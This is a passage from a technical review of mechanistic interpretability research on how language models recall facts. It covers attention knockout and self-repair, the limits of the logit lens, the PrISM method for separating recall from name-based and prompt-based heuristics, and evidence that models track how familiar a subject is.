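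A researcher can look for compensation by removing a second component after the first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 small and the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying the name. Removing them reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

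To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much removing each component harms the intact model's performance, then measure it again with the main heads removed. Components whose removal does more harm the second time are likely backups. The method separated the eight known backup heads from the others with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

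### Opposition that exists before the knockout

Some self-repair, where a model partly compensates for a knockout, doesn't require a mechanism for detecting damage. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of a word if earlier layers already predict it and it appears earlier in the text. If a researcher removes the components that predict the word, the head no longer suppresses it, which offsets part of the drop in the word's score. This head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the "Mary and John" task. They probably matter less for prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer doesn't appear in the text.

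Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that most compensation works like this. They had four models with 7–9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the stated attribute. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict.

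They changed the core's activity gradually instead of deleting it, and expressed each setting as a dose, λ. A dose of 1 is the core's normal activity for the statement, and −1 is its activity for the opposite statement. A dose of 0 is halfway between them and carries no information about which statement the model has read.

At each dose, they measured how much other units contributed to the right verdict. These units were single directions, such as the output of one neuron. For most of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

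contribution = b + γ · λ

The slope γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core, and b is its contribution at dose 0. Take a unit with b = 0.5 and γ = −1.5:

| Dose | State of the core | Contribution to the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | −1.0 |
| 0 | No true/false signal | 0.5 |
| −1 | Reversed | 2.0 |

In the intact model, this unit works against the right verdict. If a researcher removes the core's signal, the unit starts to support the verdict. Its slope stays the same, and its contribution changes only because the core's signal has changed, but the result can look like a backup switching on. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

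Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. The researchers fitted each line at three doses and tested it at two new ones, where the median error was 9% of the unit's range. This supports a gradual response rather than a sudden switch. The responses follow the line only between the normal and reversed states, and level off beyond them. The researchers chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other units.

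The same law can describe a backup that seems inactive. With b = 1.5 and γ = −1.5, a unit contributes nothing in the intact model and 1.5 once the core's signal is gone. Gong and colleagues warn that measuring only the intact model would miss such a backup. The two accounts therefore differ more over whether the backup was ever really dormant than over what an experiment would find.

Deleting a neuron can also be misleading because the dose varies between pairs of statements. Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, well past the −1 of a full reversal. If the two values were 3 and 2.6, the dose would be −14. A researcher who zeroes the neuron for both pairs therefore unintentionally runs two very different experiments.

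These results are only indirect evidence about attention knockout. The models gave true/false answers instead of producing an attribute, and the researchers changed single directions, whereas attention knockout blocks every head over several layers. A similar test for factual prompts would reduce the final token's attention to the subject step by step and check whether the answer's score changes gradually.

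### Internal states that no text would produce

Rushing and Nanda also warn that removing a component can put a model into a state that no input would cause. Training doesn't optimize the model's behavior in such a state, so the result may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. In a simple example, a model's normal vectors all lie within a circle of radius 1. A researcher combines the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1). Both points are on the circle, but the result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the center and therefore outside it. The three intervention methods that Grant and colleagues tested on real models also produced unusual vectors, but they didn't test attention knockout.

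An unusual vector is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a pathway that the model wouldn't otherwise use, which may even produce the result the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues reduce this risk by training the intervention to keep vectors close to normal ones. A knockout has nothing to train, so it can't use this method, but Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeros, which change the vector's length the most, or holding the normalization fixed.

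Attention knockout sets weights to zero rather than outputs, but the remaining weights then grow. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derive an approximation for the effect of this in models that process images and text. For a single head, if the answer's score changes in proportion to the attention weights, their formula simplifies to:

change in score = w · (g_rest − g_subject)

Here w is the subject's normal weight, and g_subject and g_rest are the score gained per unit of attention to the subject and, on average, to the other tokens. Suppose w is 0.6 and g_subject is 2. If the other tokens contribute nothing, blocking the subject lowers the score by 1.2. If g_rest is also 2, the score doesn't change, even though the head was taking useful information from the subject. If g_rest is 3, the score rises by 0.6.

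Removing the subject's contribution without changing the other weights would lower the score by 1.2 in all three cases. Attention knockout instead measures the subject's contribution relative to whatever replaces it, which could matter when the prompt's wording already favors the answer. Reporting both measurements would show how much of an effect comes from the increase in the other weights.

The distortion can be especially large when the first token of a prompt is blocked. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that initial tokens often attract very high attention weights. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant, so the surplus goes to the first token. If that token normally gets 90% of the weight, blocking it multiplies the weights of all the other tokens by ten. This may explain why blocking the first token harms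 GPT-2 XL's predictions whatever the token is, and it is a good reason to leave that token unblocked.

However, blocking a token that receives high attention doesn't always do damage. In one of the audio-visual models, the final token's attention to the video rose sharply at layer 31, mostly because of a few such tokens. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked that attention from layer 31 onward, accuracy stayed at 42.24%. The model had other such tokens at the start of the prompt, which may have absorbed the surplus attention.

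### Information that the logit lens can't read

The extraction rate and the attributes rate avoid these side effects when measured in an intact model, but both depend on the logit lens, which is least reliable in early layers. The attributes rate at the subject's last token could therefore rise across layers partly because the vectors become easier for the lens to decode. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, because the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate.

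*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) gives an example of how the lens can mislead. In early layers, most of the lens's top tokens were outside the 1,000 most frequent in the vocabulary. This is probably because the lens fails to decode these layers, rather than because models begin with unusual words and move toward common ones. If the lens's top tokens are more or less arbitrary, most will fall outside the top 1,000, since nearly all of the vocabulary does.

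The tuned lens is an alternative that translates each layer's vector before applying the output matrix:

scores = U · (Aℓ · x + bℓ)

U is the model's output matrix, and researchers train a separate Aℓ and bℓ for each layer so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) compares the two lenses on a prompt where a model has to produce "worst" from "the best of times". The relevant steps appeared only in layers 9–11 with the logit lens, but with the tuned lens an MLP unit was already promoting "worst" in layer 3.

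A low extraction rate in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent. But the tuned lens can also show an answer that isn't there yet, because its training makes it better at showing what a model will predict than what the model is currently computing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). If vectors for Swedish-sounding names usually lead to "Sweden", the tuned lens might learn to output "Sweden" before the model has computed it.

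Even a correct reading can overstate a sublayer's importance. Late MLPs often lower the score of the top answer, so an attention sublayer may rank "Apple" first and still have a small net effect.

### Percentages that depend on the starting probability

Relative change in probability lets researchers compare confident and hesitant predictions, but the same change in the answer's internal score can produce very different percentage changes. The table shows the effect of lowering or raising that score by 1 while all other scores stay the same.

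| Starting probability | Score falls by 1 | Score rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −15% | +7% |
| 50% | −46% | +46% |
| 2% | −63% | +163% |

A knockout that lowers the score by the same amount on every prompt would seem to affect low-confidence predictions about four times as much as very high-confidence ones. If recalled answers start with a higher probability than guesses, they could show smaller drops even if they depend on the subject just as much.

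Because of the imbalance in the last row, a few rises can cancel out many drops in an average. Rushing and Nanda had a similar problem when they expressed self-repair as a share of a head's contribution. Small contributions produced extreme shares, so for one estimate they limited the share to between 0 and 100%.

Researchers can avoid much of this by reporting the change in the answer's score, as McGrath and colleagues did, or its lead over a particular alternative, as Gong and colleagues did. They can also compare only prompts with similar starting probabilities. Saynova and colleagues partly did this by repeating causal tracing on 1,000 low-probability examples and by reporting results without normalization.

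### What a drop or a rise can establish

A large drop is good evidence that the prediction depended on the blocked connection if the first token is left unblocked and blocking another position in the same layers causes a smaller drop. But the drop doesn't show whether the connection carried a stored fact or only a name cue.

A small drop is much weaker evidence, because the information may have taken another route or later layers may have compensated. To show that the model didn't need the subject, a researcher would have to show that the prediction also holds when no later position can attend to the subject in any layer. A simpler check is to replace the subject. If the model still answers "Sweden" with similar confidence for people with Italian, Korean and Nigerian names, the answer probably comes from the wording.

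A rise means that, under the experiment's conditions, the blocked connection was on balance suppressing the answer. Saynova and colleagues found such rises when they blocked GPT-2 XL's attention to the subject on prompts with prompt bias. One explanation is that the wording favored the answer while the subject favored other answers. But a rise can also come from attention weights that grow after the knockout or from the normalization step. It therefore supports this explanation only if it persists when the other weights and the normalization are held fixed.

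## How can recalled answers be sorted from heuristic ones before looking inside the model?

To test whether information flows differently in recall and in heuristic predictions, researchers need prompts for which they already know how the model reached its answer. They have to learn this from evidence outside the experiment. If they labeled an answer as recalled because blocking the subject harmed it, they couldn't then use that answer to show that recall depends on the subject.

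Saynova and colleagues therefore sorted prompts using only the model's outputs and outside information about the subject. They called this method PrISM (Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model Behavior). They built separate datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B because models differ in the facts they have stored and the cues they respond to.

### The sorting procedure

PrISM covers seven relations: place of birth, place of death, citizenship, field of work, country of origin, place of founding, and which country or region a city is the capital of. For each relation, ParaRel supplies between 5 and 16 wordings, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". The researchers look at the model's three most likely next tokens for each prompt and treat each one as a separate prediction. They then ask three questions:

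1. Is the prediction of the right type? If the prompt calls for a place and the model continues with "the" or "with", it is producing ordinary text, not completing a fact.
2. Is the prediction stable? It counts as confident if it is among the top three for at least five wordings, and as guesswork if it is among the top three for only one.
3. Could a surface cue explain a confident prediction, and is the subject well known? The prediction is heuristic if there is a cue and the model can't have stored the fact. It is exact fact recall if there is no cue, the subject's Wikipedia page has a page-view score above 1,000, and the answer is correct.

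The page-view score uses Wikipedia traffic from 2019. For an answer to count as guesswork, the score must be 1,000 or less, so that the model is unlikely to have stored the fact. A guess can still be correct. For example, GPT-2 XL's second choice for "Haydn Bendall is originally from" was "England", which the dataset lists as a guess even though the recorded answer, Essex, is in England.

Saynova and colleagues wanted clear examples of each category, not a label for every prompt, so they leave out the many predictions that fit none of the categories. They exclude, for example, a prediction that is among the top three for three wordings. They also exclude a correct answer about a famous person whose name suggests that answer. Astrid Lindgren's birthplace would therefore be left out of the recall set even if the model had stored it, because the model could also be responding to her Swedish-sounding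 name.

The researchers chose the threshold of five wordings by inspecting examples, and it is stricter for relations with fewer wordings. A confident prediction must be among the top three for all five wordings of place of birth, but it needs to be there for only five of the sixteen wordings of country of origin.

### Looking for surface cues

PrISM uses three filters to find cues. The first, the lexical overlap filter, checks whether the answer appears in the subject's name, as when a model completes "San Salcos, the capital of" with "Sal". When Poerner and colleagues introduced this filter, it removed 12% of the LAMA questions they used, including 81% of those about manufacturers, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla.

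The second filter tests for name bias by having the model complete "Thomas Ong is a common name in the following country:" and a similar sentence about cities. The filter flags the original prediction if it is among the top ten tokens for either sentence. Poerner and colleagues had asked BERT about first names and surnames separately and considered only its top three answers. Their version removed 58% of the questions about native languages. In PrISM, the filter works only for questions about people's birthplace, place of death and citizenship.

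The third filter tests for prompt bias by replacing the subject with a general word such as "He", "She" or "It". For example, "Tokyo is the capital city of" becomes "It is the capital city of". If the original prediction is still among the model's top ten tokens for the new prompt, the wording alone may have been enough to produce it.

This filter builds on the hidden-subject experiments by Cao and colleagues, who also found that a badly matched prompt can score better than a suitable one. BERT correctly predicted where people worked 40.25% of the time with the prompt "was born in", but only 11.01% with "used to work in". The places BERT tends to predict after "was born in" happened to be closer to the dataset's answers.

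Checking ten tokens makes it less likely that a heuristic prediction will be counted as recall, but it probably also removes many recalled facts. For example, if a model tends to list the United States after "He is a citizen of", the filter will flag that answer even for people whose citizenship the model has stored.

For the heuristic examples, Saynova and colleagues invented the subjects, since a model can't have stored a fact about something that doesn't exist. For relations about people, they generated 1,000 fantasy names, plus 200 names each that sound German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese. They also invented towns, bands, companies, and book and magazine titles. They removed any name that exactly matched an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then kept only confident predictions with exactly one type of cue.

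### Four examples

These four predictions by GPT-2 XL show how the procedure works:

| Prompt | Prediction | Wordings with this prediction in the top three | Page-view score | Cue | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore | 7 | 1,418 | None found | Exact fact recall |
| Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of | Ukraine | 6 | 0 | Name | Heuristic prediction |
| Sonar Kollektiv originated in | Russia | 1 | 215 | Not needed | Guesswork |
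| Nara also enjoyed success in | the | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Ordinary text |

The last prompt comes from a Wikipedia sentence that continues with "singles". "The" is not a possible answer to a factual question, so the first step removes this example. "Russia" is the right type of answer for Sonar Kollektiv but appears for only one wording, so it counts as a guess. The correct answer is Berlin.

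Serok Nuvrome is an invented person, yet GPT-2 XL ranks "Ukraine" among its top three predictions for six of the seven prompts about his citizenship. The model also associates the name with Ukraine when asked where the name is common, so the procedure attributes the prediction to name bias.

For Thomas Ong, "Singapore" is correct and appears for all seven wordings, and no filter flags it. But Ong is a common surname in Singapore, and the page-view score is only slightly above the threshold. GPT-2 XL may have recalled his citizenship or relied on a cue that the filters missed.

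The full datasets are much larger. In this table, the number of distinct facts is in parentheses.

| Model | Exact fact recall | Heuristic predictions | Guesswork | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,322 (191) | 8,352 (1,868) | 3,282 (3,181) | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,481 (580) | 8,414 (1,960) | 2,917 (2,846) | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,995 (601) | 9,224 (2,062) | 2,822 (2,220) | 1,000 |

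The 1,322 prompts in the recall set for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts, in about seven wordings each. The categories also differ in ways other than how the model reached its answer, which complicates any comparison of what happens inside the model. For example, every recalled answer is correct, while the heuristic predictions have no correct answer because their subjects don't exist.

### How many CounterFact prompts test recall?

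Saynova and colleagues used the same filters in their audit of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts for GPT-2 XL. Of the 510 prompts they flagged, 335 had signs of prompt bias, 155 of name bias and 20 of both. They found no lexical overlap. An example of name bias is "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of", which the model completes with "Italy". Name cues were very common where the researchers could check for them: the filter flagged 175 of the 205 prompts about people, or 85%. (The paper gives 92.5%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

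Combining these results with the page-view scores gives the following breakdown. It leaves out 28 prompts that are missing from the published scores.

| Page-view score | Cue found | No cue found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| 1,000 or below | 172 | 193 | 365 |

Some answers to the 478 prompts with a well-known subject and no cue may still be guesses. CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so the researchers couldn't test whether the answers stayed the same when the prompt was reworded.

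The two criteria agree only weakly. If GPT-2 XL had stored few facts about little-known subjects, most of its correct answers about them should come from cues. But the filters flagged 47% of the prompts about little-known subjects, compared with 41% of those about well-known ones. Saynova and colleagues suspect that many of the 193 unflagged prompts about little-known subjects contain cues that the filters missed. The model may also have stored some obscure facts, or many of the cues found for well-known subjects may have played no part in its answers.

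The evidence for the prompt-bias filter is better. Adding noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, tended to reduce the answer's probability by a smaller share when the filter had flagged the prompt (correlation −0.41). The filter therefore does identify prompts whose answers depend less on the subject, though far from perfectly.

The noise experiment also revealed 37 prompts where the answer lost some of its probability, but less than 40%. Some of these give the answer away, such as one ending in "plays the sport of ice", which leaves little choice but "hockey". Eight prompts in the sample contain the word "not". One of them says Louis Bonaparte's language "is not the language of the", and the model completes it with "French". The dataset counts this as correct, although the sentence states the opposite of the fact. These problems arose because Meng and colleagues let the model write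 part of the prompt before it reached the answer.

### What the filters miss

Saynova and colleagues caution that a filter can show only that the model could have used a heuristic. For example, GPT-2 XL may associate Giuseppe Angeli's name with Italy and still have recalled his citizenship.

The filters also miss some cues. When the researchers tested GPT-2 XL on invented subjects, they found 1,771 confident predictions for which no filter detected a cue. None of these can be recall, since the subjects don't exist. If the researchers counted these predictions in the same way as the 8,352 heuristic prompts they kept, the filters missed roughly one in six of the combined total.

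The largest group, 938 predictions, concerned invented capitals. The name-bias filter doesn't cover towns, although a town's name can suggest a country as a person's can. In other cases, the model seems to have confused the subject with someone real. It associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon.

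Saynova and colleagues excluded these predictions from the heuristic set, but the same kinds of cues could affect real subjects in the recall set. Requiring subjects to be well known reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A famous town's name may suggest its country, so the model could answer correctly even without having stored the fact.

### Are page views a good sign of memory?

The page-view score is a proxy for how often the subject appears in the training text, which is meant to indicate whether the model has stored the fact. The idea comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), which tested ten models on 14,000 questions about subjects of widely varying popularity.

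Models were more often correct about popular subjects, as measured by page views. The correlation between popularity and accuracy was about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model but only about 0.1 for GPT-Neo-1.3B. GPT-Neo-1.3B is close in size to GPT-2 XL, so page views may be a poor guide to what GPT-2 XL has stored.

How well popularity indicates recall also depends on the relation. For questions about countries, Mallen and colleagues found high accuracy but no clear trend with popularity, and concluded that models often use surface cues to answer questions about less popular subjects. Several of PrISM's relations also have countries as answers. For such questions, a popularity score above 1,000 can't by itself rule out a heuristic, so the cue filters are necessary.

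There is stronger evidence that page views reflect how familiar a name is to a model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared page views with signals of familiarity inside 22 models and found an average correlation of 0.70. But a model can be familiar with a name without having stored the person's birthplace.

Page views are also counted per person or thing, whereas a prompt uses one particular name for it. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* found that accuracy depends on how common that name is and on how often the subject appears under any name. Models were fairly robust to spelling variations but less so to aliases and abbreviations. PrISM's paraphrases reword the relation but keep the name the same, so they don't test the effect of changing the name.

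Researchers who train new models on known text can replace page views with actual counts of how often a subject is mentioned. *LMEnt* (2025) provides 12 models trained on English Wikipedia, with 7.3 million annotations marking the people and things that each document mentions. A researcher can look up when a model encountered a subject during training, even where the text used a pronoun instead of the name.

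*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on biographies and tested them on new biographies of the same people, so a model couldn't succeed just by repeating a memorized sentence. It also compared the results with a baseline for a model that knows nothing about the individuals. This method gives much better control over what a model could have learned, but it can't show which facts an existing model such as GPT-2 XL has stored.

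### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

PrISM starts with a prediction and estimates how the model produced it. Calderon and colleagues, in the study of 13 models introduced earlier, start with a fact and test whether the model can access it. They ask each question eight times and calculate a grade:

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A fact counts as encoded, meaning stored somewhere in the model, if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks. In both, the model reads the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact, typically about 100 words. It then either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. A fact counts as known if the grade is above 0.5 on all four questions asked without this text, two about the attribute and two about the subject.

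Suppose a model reads the beginning of an article and tries eight times to complete a sentence about where a band first performed. If it is correct six times, the grade is 0.75, so the fact is encoded. If the model can then name the venue when asked about the band but not the band when asked about the venue, the fact is encoded but not known. Calderon and colleagues call this a recall failure if the model still fails after writing out intermediate reasoning.

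Their results make page views harder to interpret for recent models. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least popular fifth. Without intermediate reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the unpopular ones. So for this model, a low page-view score suggests that a fact is hard to recall, not that it is missing. The original interpretation works better for small models. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, for example, had failed to encode 85% of the facts.

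However, the encoding test doesn't distinguish recall from heuristics the way PrISM tries to. Calderon and colleagues avoided most heuristics by choosing facts that are hard to guess, but the test doesn't detect when a model uses one. If they had included Astrid Lindgren's country of birth, a model could have passed all the questions that ask for the country by guessing from her name.

A model might also complete the original passage because it has memorized the exact words. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on texts about invented events and found that the conditions that favor verbatim memorization may differ from those that favor learning the facts. Models learned the facts better from varied documents than from structured lists. Some facts that count as encoded may therefore be available only as part of a memorized passage.

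Neither method identifies cases where a model has stored a fact but answers from a cue instead. PrISM's heuristic set contains only invented subjects, about whom the model has stored nothing. Calderon and colleagues can show that a fact is encoded but not known, but they do not show what produced the wrong answer. A model might encode Daniel Ceccaldi's native language, fail to recall it when asked directly, and answer "Italian" because of his name. Combining the two methods would let researchers look for such cases.

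### Are recall and heuristics different operations?

All these tests assume a meaningful difference between remembering a fact and applying a general rule. Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined this assumption in a post about how models look up facts. In pure memorization, the examples a model has seen don't help with a new one, beyond showing which answers are common. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help identify Donovan Mitchell's team. In generalization, earlier examples show a rule that also works for new ones.

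Many factual questions involve both recall and heuristics, a mix the post calls "memorization with rules of thumb". In its example of English plurals, adding "s" works for most nouns, but a model has to memorize exceptions such as "children". Questions about nationality are similar, since a person's name often suggests the right country but some people are exceptions.

A model with a good rule may not need to store the cases that follow it. It could get Astrid Lindgren's native language right from her name alone, but it would have to store something specific about Daniel Ceccaldi to answer that his is French. This suggests that a correct answer that contradicts the cues is the clearest evidence of recall. PrISM's recall set requires only that the filters find no cue in favor of the answer, which is a weaker condition.

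The post also distinguishes features that apply to a single example, such as being Michael Jordan, from those that many examples share, such as having the first name George. Exact fact recall depends on the first kind, while name bias depends on the second. Tasks rarely involve only one kind. The team studied how Pythia-2.8B looks up the sports of 1,500 athletes because it seemed hard to guess a person's sport from their name. Even so, a simple classifier could predict the sport better than chance from the initial vector of the name's last token. The team thought such cues were too weak to explain the model's performance.

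Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, considers whether recall is a distinct operation inside a network. An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, which can be described in two ways. In one, each output combines many inputs, as when "Michael" and "Jordan" produce a representation of Michael Jordan. In the other, each input retrieves stored outputs, as when Michael Jordan produces "basketball". The calculation is the same either way, so the mathematics alone can't determine which description fits.

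Beckmann proposes a way to tell them apart, which has yet to be tested on a trained model. For an output feature k, it measures how much of the total weight comes from a single input:

CRₖ = maxᵢ |wᵢₖ| / Σᵢ |wᵢₖ|

Here wᵢₖ is the weight from input feature i to output feature k. A ratio near 1 suggests retrieval, and a ratio near 0 suggests that many inputs jointly produce the output. If "Sweden" has a weight of 1.8 from a feature for Astrid Lindgren and 0.1 from each of two other features, the ratio is 1.8 / 2.0, or 0.9.

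But the ratio would also be 0.9 if the weight of 1.8 came from a feature for Swedish-sounding names. In Beckmann's sense, the model would be retrieving a stored association in both cases, though only the first association is specific to Lindgren. Exact fact recall and name bias would then differ in what triggers the association, but could use the same operation to retrieve it.

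## Does information flow differently in recall, heuristic predictions and guesses?

Recall and name bias could use different positions and layers even if both retrieve associations through the same operation. To test this, Saynova and colleagues ran the standard experiments separately on each PrISM category, with the same settings as the original studies.

### Four categories, four patterns

The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL. The percentages are approximate drops in the answer's probability at the depth where blocking had the largest effect.

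| Category | Blocking the subject | Blocking the other tokens | Extraction at the final token | Strongest effect in causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15–45% | Higher rates than in the CounterFact sample | Middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% | Low rates | Late layers at the final token |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% | Mostly late MLPs | Late layers at the final token |
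| Heuristic predictions | Almost none | 20% | Mostly late MLPs, at very high rates | No single position |

Recalled answers depend heavily on the subject of the prompt. Predictions in ordinary text depend little on it, which makes sense for a prompt like "Nara also enjoyed success in", where "the" is a likely next word whoever Nara is. Guesses depend on both the subject and the rest of the prompt, and the subject matters more in early layers than in late ones. Heuristic predictions don't depend strongly on either part of the prompt.

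For recall, Saynova and colleagues write "15% to 45%", which could be a range or a comparison of their 15% with the 45% that Geva and colleagues had measured. The comparison better fits Saynova and colleagues' conclusion that the relation's words matter less in recall than earlier work suggested.

They also suggest that the earlier results were averages over recall and guesswork, and the numbers roughly fit. An equal mixture of the two categories would give a drop of 60% for the subject, the same as Geva and colleagues found, and about 33% for the other tokens if the figure for recall is 15%. This is only a plausibility check, since the largest drops may occur at different depths in the two categories.

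The extraction rates also differ between categories. Late MLPs at the final token ranked the answer first more often for heuristic predictions, whose rates are plotted on a scale up to 90%, compared with 35% for the other categories. The researchers conclude that these MLPs produce the answer from the most recent token and some earlier information, without retrieving anything about the subject.

For guesses, hardly any sublayer ranked the answer first or even in the top three, though it did appear in the top ten. The researchers infer that late MLPs gradually raise its probability using information about both the subject and the relation. The extraction rate may also be lower because PrISM's guesses include the model's second and third choices, such as "England" for Haydn Bendall. A sublayer that ranks the model's first choice at the top doesn't count as extracting the second.

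### What causal tracing adds

In causal tracing, only recalled answers showed a clear peak at the middle-layer MLPs of the subject's last token, where Meng and colleagues had located fact retrieval. For heuristic predictions, no position stood out, although the subject's last token mattered more than in ordinary text. The results for Llama 2 7B and 13B support the same conclusions, but the knockout and extraction results come from GPT-2 XL alone.

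Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 recalled answers with 340 heuristic predictions and 330 guesses. The average still peaked in the middle layers, although 67% of the sample came from categories that don't show this peak on their own. The recalled answers alone could produce it. If restoring a middle-layer state recovered 50% of the lost probability for recalled answers and 5% for the others, the average for this mixture would be about 20%, which would still be a peak if restoring any other state recovered less.

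The peak was stronger when the researchers didn't put the prompts on the same scale, because recalled answers tend to have higher probabilities. So the results support Meng and colleagues' claim for recall, but a peak in an average over prompts doesn't show that most of those prompts involve recall.

### Can a classifier recognize recall?

Differences between averages don't guarantee that a single prediction can be classified, so Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify a prediction's category from its causal-tracing results. The network received the effects of restoring each layer at three positions: the subject's first token, the subject's last token and the final token. They trained it on 750 examples per category and tested it on others.

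It was right for 72–78% of the test examples, depending on the model, compared with 25% for random guessing. The published tables of its errors, which contain 250 test examples per category, also show how often it confused recall with heuristics:

| Model | Correct overall | Recall identified as recall | Recall mistaken for a heuristic | Heuristic mistaken for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 73% | 72% | 21% | 11% |
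| Llama 2 7B | 78% | 87% | 7% | 9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74% | 81% | 5% | 6% |

Among the recalled and heuristic examples that the classifier labelled as one or the other, it was correct 82% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 91% for Llama 2 7B and 93% for Llama 2 13B. Guesses were harder to classify: for Llama 2 13B, it mistook 49 of the 250 guesses for recall, compared with 15 of the heuristic predictions.

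These rates come from a test with equal numbers in each category. If instead 20% of GPT-2 XL's answers were recalled and 80% were heuristic, then out of 1,000 answers the classifier would correctly label 144 as recall and mislabel about 90 heuristic ones as recall. Nearly four in ten of its "recall" labels would be wrong.

The test may also have been too easy. The recall set contains each fact in several wordings, and Saynova and colleagues don't report keeping all wordings of a fact together in either the training set or the test set. If they split the prompts at random, the classifier would have been tested mostly on facts it was trained on in other wordings.

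The classifier used causal tracing, so its accuracy isn't direct evidence about attention knockout. It also learned to reproduce the PrISM labels, and could have done so using any difference between the categories, including one unrelated to recall.

### Recall or familiarity?

The most obvious difference is that the subject is real and well known in every recalled answer and invented in every heuristic prediction. The experiments may therefore be detecting whether the model recognizes the subject rather than how it reached the answer.

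Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, give a reason to take this seriously. They studied Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

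Some features at the name's last token were active almost only for known subjects, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the features for unknown subjects responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to a nonexistent film called "20 Angry Men". In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the features that best separated the two groups appeared from about layer 9.

These features also affect attention from the final token to the subject, the connection that attention knockout removes. The heads that extract attributes attended more to known subjects than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature at the subject, attention to the subject fell, even for known subjects. Strengthening the "known" feature raised attention to the subject.

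Blocking attention to an unfamiliar subject may therefore have little effect because there is less attention to block. If blocking a subject with an attention weight of 0.6 lowers the answer's score by 1.2 and the other tokens contribute nothing, blocking a subject with a weight of 0.1 would lower it by only 0.2.

Familiarity can also differ when there is little or no recall. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared the internal activity of four Polish language models on well-known, obscure and invented subjects, before the models began to answer. For two simple statistics of MLP activity, the probability that a randomly chosen well-known subject scored higher than a randomly chosen invented one was 0.95–1.00, where 0.5 is chance.

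The measures separated well-known subjects from obscure real ones just as well, so the signal isn't only a reaction to made-up spelling. The smallest model also distinguished well-known from invented names almost perfectly, yet it gave consistently correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes under Brzezinka's strict grading, and about only six under a more lenient one. The measures were much worse at predicting whether an answer about a famous athlete would be correct, and none did so reliably across models. A classifier trained on PrISM could likewise succeed by detecting famous names.

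In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma 2 model about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. Before the first layer, the length of the name's vector already distinguished real places from invented ones with 83% accuracy. From layer 5 onward, a simple classifier separated them perfectly.

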